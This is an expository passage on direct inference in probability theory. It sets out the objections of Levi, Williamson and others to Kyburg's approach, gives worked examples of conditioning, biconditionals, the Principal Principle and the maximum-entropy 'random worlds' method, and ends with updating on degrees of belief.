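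A defender of the argument can reply that someone ignorant about birds has no reason to think a sample with 90% fliers is less representative than one with 50%. Direct inference doesn't supply this claim about the prior. The claim is true under method II and random propensities, where the probability that the sample matches the population stays practically 1 after the agent sees that 90% of the sample flies.

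The claim doesn't need to be exactly true, however. In a very large population, finding 90% fliers in a sample of 2,500 is roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ times as likely if 90% of all birds fly as if half do. An agent who initially gave proportions near 90% a total probability of one in a trillion would still become almost certain that the true proportion is near 90%. So Williams's argument works for nearly anyone whose doubts about a proportion don't grow with the number of birds. Under random worlds, the odds against 90% grow exponentially with the number of birds in the domain, so no sample of fixed size can overcome them.

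## Does direct inference agree with conditioning and with known chances?

Conditioning is the standard way to update degrees of belief on learning that a statement θ is true. One discards the worlds in which θ is false and keeps the relative weights of the others. The new degree of belief in φ is then the old degree of belief in "φ and θ" divided by the old degree of belief in θ.

Today's belief must then be the weighted average of the beliefs one might hold after the news, as the hepatitis report example showed. Theories of direct inference also assign beliefs to an agent before and after learning something, but these beliefs are not guaranteed to average out in this way.

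### Levi's objection to Kyburg

The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1977 that Kyburg's answers do not agree with conditioning. His example concerned whether a Swede called Petersen is a Protestant. Kyburg's *The Basic Bayesian Blunder* retells it with measuring instruments. A firm makes three types of instrument, and a measurement counts as accurate if it falls within a fixed margin of the true value.

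| Instrument | Share of measurements that are accurate |
|---|---|
| Type A | 88.5–88.9% |
| Type B | 90.5–90.9% |
| Type C | 91.5–91.9% |
| All three together | 89.9–90.1% |

Someone takes a measurement, and we don't know which type they used. Direct inference gives a probability of about 0.90 that the measurement is accurate. If we learn that they used type C, the probability becomes about 0.917.

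Now suppose we learn only that they did not use type C. We know only that the figure for types A and B combined must lie between 88.5% and 90.9%. That range contains the more precise figure for all three types. Kyburg's strength rule is to use the more precise of two figures that don't conflict, so the probability stays at 0.90. It also stays at 0.90 if we learn only that they did not use type B.

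Let c be our probability that they used type C. The average rule requires

0.90 = c × 0.917 + (1 − c) × 0.90,

which is true only if c = 0. The same argument for type B gives that type a probability of 0 as well. We would then have to be certain that they used type A, in which case the probability of accuracy should have been 0.887 all along. The narrow ranges in the table leave some slack, but too little. They allow c to be at most 1/8 and the probability of type B to be at most 1/3, so type A has at least 54%. Ruling out type C would then give at most 0.897, which is below the required 0.899.

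Levi concluded that the strength rule is unacceptable, while Kyburg concluded that we should keep it and give up conditioning where the two conflict. Levi would allow direct inference only for individuals that are random members of the reference class. Kyburg replied that this abandons direct inference, since we would then need to know how someone chose the instrument, which the statistics don't include. In *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, Kyburg also complained that Levi's way of getting chances from frequencies, applied generally, leads to "generally trivial results".

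The main argument for conditioning is that an agent who plans to change beliefs in any other way can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. In Kyburg's example, an agent gives S a probability of 0.3–0.4 and "S and T" a probability of 0.1–0.2. Conditioning on S would then give T at most 0.67, but the agent plans to give it 0.7–0.8 after learning S. A bettor who knows this bets against S, bets on T conditional on S, and bets against T once S has happened. The bettor wins 6 units if S is false, 1 if S and T are both true, and 3 if only S is true.

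Kyburg answers that an agent may change the odds on offer when evidence comes in, as successful bookmakers do. This case could not arise in Kyburg's system, because only the strength rule produces real violations of conditioning. But the instruments are an example of such a violation. With the figures rounded to 0.90 and 0.917, a bettor can buy a bet on accuracy from the agent at 0.90 and sell it back after the firm reveals whether the instrument was type C. The bettor gains 0.017 if it was and breaks even if it wasn't. With the full ranges, the bettor risks losing 0.002 for a chance to gain 0.014. This is less damaging to the rule than a certain loss would be, but it still counts against it.

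Kyburg thinks the conflict goes well beyond the strength rule. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.01 to success on the first trial, and 0.02 to success on the second given success on the first. Then 16 trials all succeed. Whatever the long-run rate, the statistician Jerzy Neyman's confidence limits contain it in at least 90% of such sets of trials. For 16 successes in 16 trials, those limits are 80% and 100%, so direct inference gives a probability of at least 0.9 that the long-run rate is 80% or more.

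Conditioning can give a very different answer. If the prior over the rate is a beta distribution, the usual choice here, the two starting figures determine it. After 16 successes the probability of another is only 0.15, and a long-run rate above 80% remains practically impossible. Williams's argument about samples faced the same difficulty.

### How random worlds avoids the objection

Random worlds must satisfy the average rule because Bacchus and colleagues always condition the same fixed prior. The rule also holds in the limit whenever the limits exist.

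For the instruments, the direct inference theorem gives 0.90 when we don't know the type. Maximum entropy supplies the missing shares, which round to 47% for type A, 30% for type B and 24% for type C. Learning that the instrument was not type C lowers the degree of belief to 0.895, and learning that it was not type B lowers it to 0.897. Both decreases are expected, since each piece of news excludes one of the better types.

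The values depend on the shares, which nobody has measured. The firm's figures are consistent with any share for type A from 35% to 57%, so the value after ruling out type C could be anywhere from 0.887 to 0.90. Kyburg's answer of 0.90 is correct only if nobody uses type C. A set of priors would give a range, which would describe the evidence better than either 0.895 or 0.90.

### Learning that two unrelated facts stand or fall together

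Conditioning can also change a direct inference when the new information seems irrelevant to it. Suppose 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, 70% live north of the river, and the two properties are otherwise unrelated. Eric is jaundiced. A colleague who has seen his file tells the doctor that Eric has hepatitis if and only if he lives north of the river.

Of every 100 jaundiced patients, 56 are northerners with hepatitis, 24 are southerners with it, 14 are northerners without it, and 6 are southerners without it. The colleague's remark rules out the southerners with hepatitis and the northerners without it. Of the remaining 62 patients, 56 have hepatitis, so the degree of belief rises from 0.8 to 56/62, or about 0.90.

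In general, let h be the probability of hepatitis and q the probability of living in the north. If the two are independent, the probability of hepatitis after learning the biconditional (the "if and only if" statement) is

hq / (hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)).

This is the formula used for Quakers and Republicans. Because of the biconditional, any evidence about where Eric lives is also evidence about his illness, so the 70% raises the probability of hepatitis. The evidence leaves h unchanged only if q is one half or h is 0 or 1.

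The direct inference theorem does not apply here, because the biconditional mentions Eric outside the description of his class. If the doctor knows nothing about where patients live, random worlds sets q to one half and the answer stays at 0.8. But this result depends on the vocabulary. If the language divides the south into two districts, with an even spread over all three areas, q is one third and the answer falls to 0.67.

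### Does matching known chances imply indifference?

Philosophers have debated the same formula as it applies to chances. Under David Lewis's *Principal Principle* (1980), an agent who knows the present chance of an event should adopt that chance as their degree of belief, provided that their other evidence is *admissible*. Lewis counted facts about the past as admissible but did not fully define the term. Evidence from a reliable crystal ball about tomorrow's weather would be inadmissible, since someone who has it should ignore the forecast. Kyburg remarks that the principle is simply a newly discovered version of direct inference.

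In 2017, James Hawthorne, Jürgen Landes, Christian Wallmann and Jon Williamson argued that the Principal Principle implies a principle of indifference. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and F is some unrelated statement about which the agent has no information, such as "Fred's cancer will return". Their argument relies on two judgments about admissibility:

- Learning F should leave the belief in rain at 0.7, because F is irrelevant to the weather.
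- Learning "it will rain if and only if F" should also leave it at 0.7, because the agent knows nothing about F that could count for or against rain.

The first makes rain and F independent, so the formula applies with h as the chance of rain and q as the probability of F. The second then requires

hq / (hq + (1 − h)(1 − q)) = h.

Dividing by h and multiplying out gives q = hq + (1 − h)(1 − q). Subtracting hq leaves (1 − h)q = (1 − h)(1 − q), so q = 1/2. So the agent must believe to degree 1/2 that Fred's cancer will return.

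Michael Titelbaum and Casey Hart replied that the second judgment is a mistake, one they had also found in an earlier argument for indifference by Roger White. The mistake is tempting because, by the formula, learning a biconditional between h and a statement of probability one half leaves the probability of h unchanged, and people easily treat "I know nothing about F" as if it meant that F has probability one half. Treating it that way assumes what the argument was supposed to establish.

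Richard Pettigrew objected that both judgments are false on a plausible account of admissibility, and that the intuitions behind the second also support closely related principles that contradict it. Contradictions of this sort are easy to construct. If the agent knows nothing about F or about an unrelated statement G, then the agent also knows nothing about "F and G". The argument would give all three a probability of one half, but if F and G are independent, "F and G" has probability one quarter. To avoid this, one has to restrict the argument to statements that are basic in some way, and then the answer depends on which statements the language treats as basic.

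Direct inference from proportions doesn't have this consequence. For example, a prior can weight each world as if every patient independently had a 70% chance of living in the north. This prior treats all the possible bearers of a name alike, so the direct inference theorem holds for it, yet an arbitrary patient lives in the north with probability 0.7. Excluding it requires a separate assumption that biconditionals are harmless.

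In 2018, Wallmann and Hawthorne drew a different lesson, arguing that on any Bayesian account of direct inference, several kinds of innocent-looking statements are inadmissible. In one of their examples, Maria, a craps player, believes to degree 1/6 that the next toss of two dice will be a seven. Suppose she also gives an independent probability of 0.3 to her train being late. If she learns "the toss will be a seven if and only if the train is late", conditioning lowers her probability of a seven to 0.08. If she instead learns "the toss will be a seven or the train will be late", conditioning raises it to 0.40. In this second case, it would stay at 1/6 only if she were already certain that the train would be late.

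How much this matters depends on how Maria learns the biconditional. If somebody reports it after seeing both the dice and the timetable, she has learned something about the dice, and her belief should change. Suppose instead that a friend promises to buy her dinner if and only if she throws a seven, and she had thought dinner 30% likely. Her belief in a seven should stay at 1/6 and her belief in dinner should fall to 1/6, because the promise makes dinner depend on the dice without affecting the dice. Conditioning on the biconditional alone would give the wrong answer.

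For Judy Benjamin's radio message, Grove and Halpern recommend conditioning in a larger set of possibilities that includes where the information came from. For Maria, that set would include promises that the friend might make. Random worlds doesn't add these possibilities automatically. If the knowledge base contains only the biconditional and the two figures, the method gives 0.08 whether the friend made a promise or saw the dice.

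### Williamson's objection to a single prior

Williamson (2022), in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction*, argues that no standard Bayesian account can accommodate direct inference, because such accounts derive every conditional belief from one prior. The example concerns Cheesewright, who is 21. Suppose 17% of 21-year-olds develop a cough within a year, and 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis do. Reichenbach's rule seems to give three answers:

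| What we know about Cheesewright | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|
| 21, may or may not have tuberculosis | 0.17 |
| 21, has tuberculosis | 0.97 |
| 21, does not have tuberculosis | 0.17 |

If s is the probability that Cheesewright has tuberculosis, the average rule requires 0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1 − s), so s must be 0. As with the instruments, the three answers are consistent only if one possibility has probability 0.

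The obvious solution is to change the last answer. If the 17% includes people with tuberculosis, the share among everyone else must be lower. For instance, if 1% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, the share among the rest is (0.17 − 0.0097)/0.99, or 16.2%. Williamson rejects this solution because it would let a "mischief maker" undermine any direct inference. There is always some risk factor that Cheesewright lacks, so anyone could make us lower our 0.17 by an unknown amount just by pointing this out, without naming the factor.

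This argument proves less than it seems to. If we already know that everybody lacks some risk factor, then learning that Cheesewright lacks it excludes no worlds, and conditioning leaves the belief at 0.17. The argument needs a particular risk factor. Learning that Cheesewright lacks one of those is a good reason to lower the probability, but Williamson is right that the statistics don't determine by how much. Given only the two percentages, random worlds gives an estimate that 9.5% of 21-year-olds have tuberculosis, and a probability of 0.086 for Cheesewright, who doesn't have it. That is about half the figure for the whole age group, and it depends on an absurdly high estimate of how common tuberculosis is.

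Williamson also uses biconditionals against the Principal Principle, following a 2020 paper with Wallmann. Suppose the known chance of rain is 0.7, and an agent with weak evidence gives the return of Fred's cancer a probability of 0.3. If the agent learns that one will happen if and only if the other does, the formula gives each a probability of 0.21/(0.21 + 0.21) = 0.5. Williamson thinks a value above 0.5 should at least be permissible, because a known chance is much better evidence than a weakly supported guess. The formula can't reflect that difference because it uses only the two probabilities.

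Williamson instead gives up the single prior. As in objective Bayesian inductive logic, he uses a separate probability function P_E for each body of evidence E, which matches the known frequencies or chances and otherwise has maximum entropy. The three answers about Cheesewright then belong to three different functions, so they can't contradict one another. The 0.17 for a Cheesewright without tuberculosis is also less odd than it looks, because the evidence implies that the share in that group is below 17%, and 0.17 is the edge of this range nearest to one half.

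This approach can also learn from samples, which random worlds can't. An agent who finds that 17 of 100 randomly chosen 21-year-olds develop a cough can use ordinary statistics to infer that the share among all 21-year-olds is between about 10% and 24%. Maximum entropy then gives 0.24 for Cheesewright. Williamson lets the agent's practical stakes determine how much confidence is needed to accept such a range.

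Like Kyburg, Williamson gives up conditioning as a general rule to achieve this. Williamson defends the approach by arguing that obeying the probability axioms avoids sure loss, matching the frequencies avoids loss in the long run, and maximizing entropy avoids the worst expected loss. None of these arguments covers bets placed both before and after the agent learns something, and Kyburg's agent was vulnerable to such bets. Williamson also leaves open how to tell when other evidence is more pertinent than a frequency, which was the hard part in the cases of Cheesewright's tuberculosis and Maria's dice.

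### Evidence that is itself a degree of belief

So far, all the evidence has consisted of statements that are true or false in each world. But a robot's camera may give the robot a belief of 0.9 that a block is white. This degree of belief is not true or false in a single world, so the robot cannot condition on it.

Bacchus and colleagues studied how to extend random worlds to such beliefs. Their birdwatcher, for whom about 70% of red birds and 10% of others are cardinals, now only glimpses a bird, b, and believes to degree 0.8 that it is red. The sensible answer is an average of the two percentages:

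0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58.

This is Jeffrey's rule again. It often doesn't apply directly, because the beliefs aren't about mutually exclusive possibilities. Suppose the birdwatcher also believes to degree 0.6 that the bird is small. To use Jeffrey's rule, she needs a probability for "red and small". If the two properties are independent, it is 0.48, but if she knows that all small birds are red, it is 0.6. Bacchus and colleagues describe three ways to handle such cases.

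**Cross-entropy on worlds.** The birdwatcher starts with equal weights for all worlds and moves to the weighting that satisfies her beliefs and has the lowest cross-entropy relative to the old one. The cross-entropy of new weights μ′ relative to old weights μ is the sum over all worlds of μ′ × ln(μ′/μ). If her only belief is that b is red with probability 0.8, the worlds in which b is red share 0.8 equally and the others share 0.2 equally, because any unevenness within either group would increase the cross-entropy. This gives Jeffrey's rule, which reduces to ordinary conditioning if the probability becomes 1.

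**Cross-entropy on formulas.** She lists the combinations of the statements she has beliefs about, here "red and small", "red and not small", and so on. She takes their probabilities from the original method, changes them as little as possible to fit her new beliefs, and averages as in Jeffrey's rule. This version needs no prior over worlds, so it also works for methods without one.

She replaces her belief with a statistic about a representative set. She imagines a small class S of birds that look just like b to her, and adds that b is in S, that about 80% of S are red, and that S is a negligible share of all birds. As with the magpies, in almost all worlds cardinals make up about the usual 70% of the red birds in S and 10% of the others. Direct inference from S to b then gives a degree of belief of 0.58 that b is a cardinal.

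The representative set has a precedent in physics. Like a degree of belief, the expected energy of a system is awkward because it isn't clearly a fact about the system. Physicists can treat the system as a small part of a much larger one, a "heat bath", whose total energy is fixed, and count the possible states of the whole. In 1992, Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská proposed a version of this method for reasoning about beliefs.

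Applied to random worlds, the three methods agree wherever they have been shown to apply together, and Bacchus and colleagues take this as evidence that they have found the appropriate extension. The agreement between the two cross-entropy methods is weak evidence, because a general property of cross-entropy guarantees it for any prior. The representative set is a more independent check, but the proof of its agreement covers only one-place predicates and beliefs about a single individual.

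Updating on beliefs one at a time can give a different result from updating on them together. Suppose all small birds are red, and the birdwatcher starts out thinking it equally likely that b is small and red, large and red, or large and not red. If she first sets "red" to 0.8, the three possibilities get probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Setting "small" to 0.6 then gives 0.6, 0.27 and 0.13, which raises "red" to 0.87. In the opposite order, setting "small" to 0.6 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which already makes "red" 0.8, so the second step changes nothing. Ordinary conditioning doesn't depend on the order, because discarding two sets of worlds leaves the same worlds either way.

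The birdwatcher also has to know what her 0.8 means. Jeffrey's rule treats it as her final opinion about the color, after taking into account everything she knows about birds. If the 0.8 is instead the reliability of her eyesight, so that 80% of red birds and 20% of others look red to her, she has to combine it with the proportion of birds that are red. If 30% are red, her belief that b is red should be 0.63, and her belief that it is a cardinal should be 0.48 instead of 0.58. In this case she can condition on "b looked red to me", because that sentence is true or false in each world.

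Allowing beliefs in the knowledge base also weakens direct inference. Suppose a doctor knows that Eric is jaundiced and that 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, and adds "the probability that Eric has hepatitis is 0.1". These statements are consistent, and minimizing cross-entropy over worlds gives 0.1. In the original method, the doctor would have needed some fact or statistic about Eric to justify departing from 0.8. The extended method requires no such justification, so it also allows the perverse doctor to be sure, for no reason, that Eric is one of the healthy patients.
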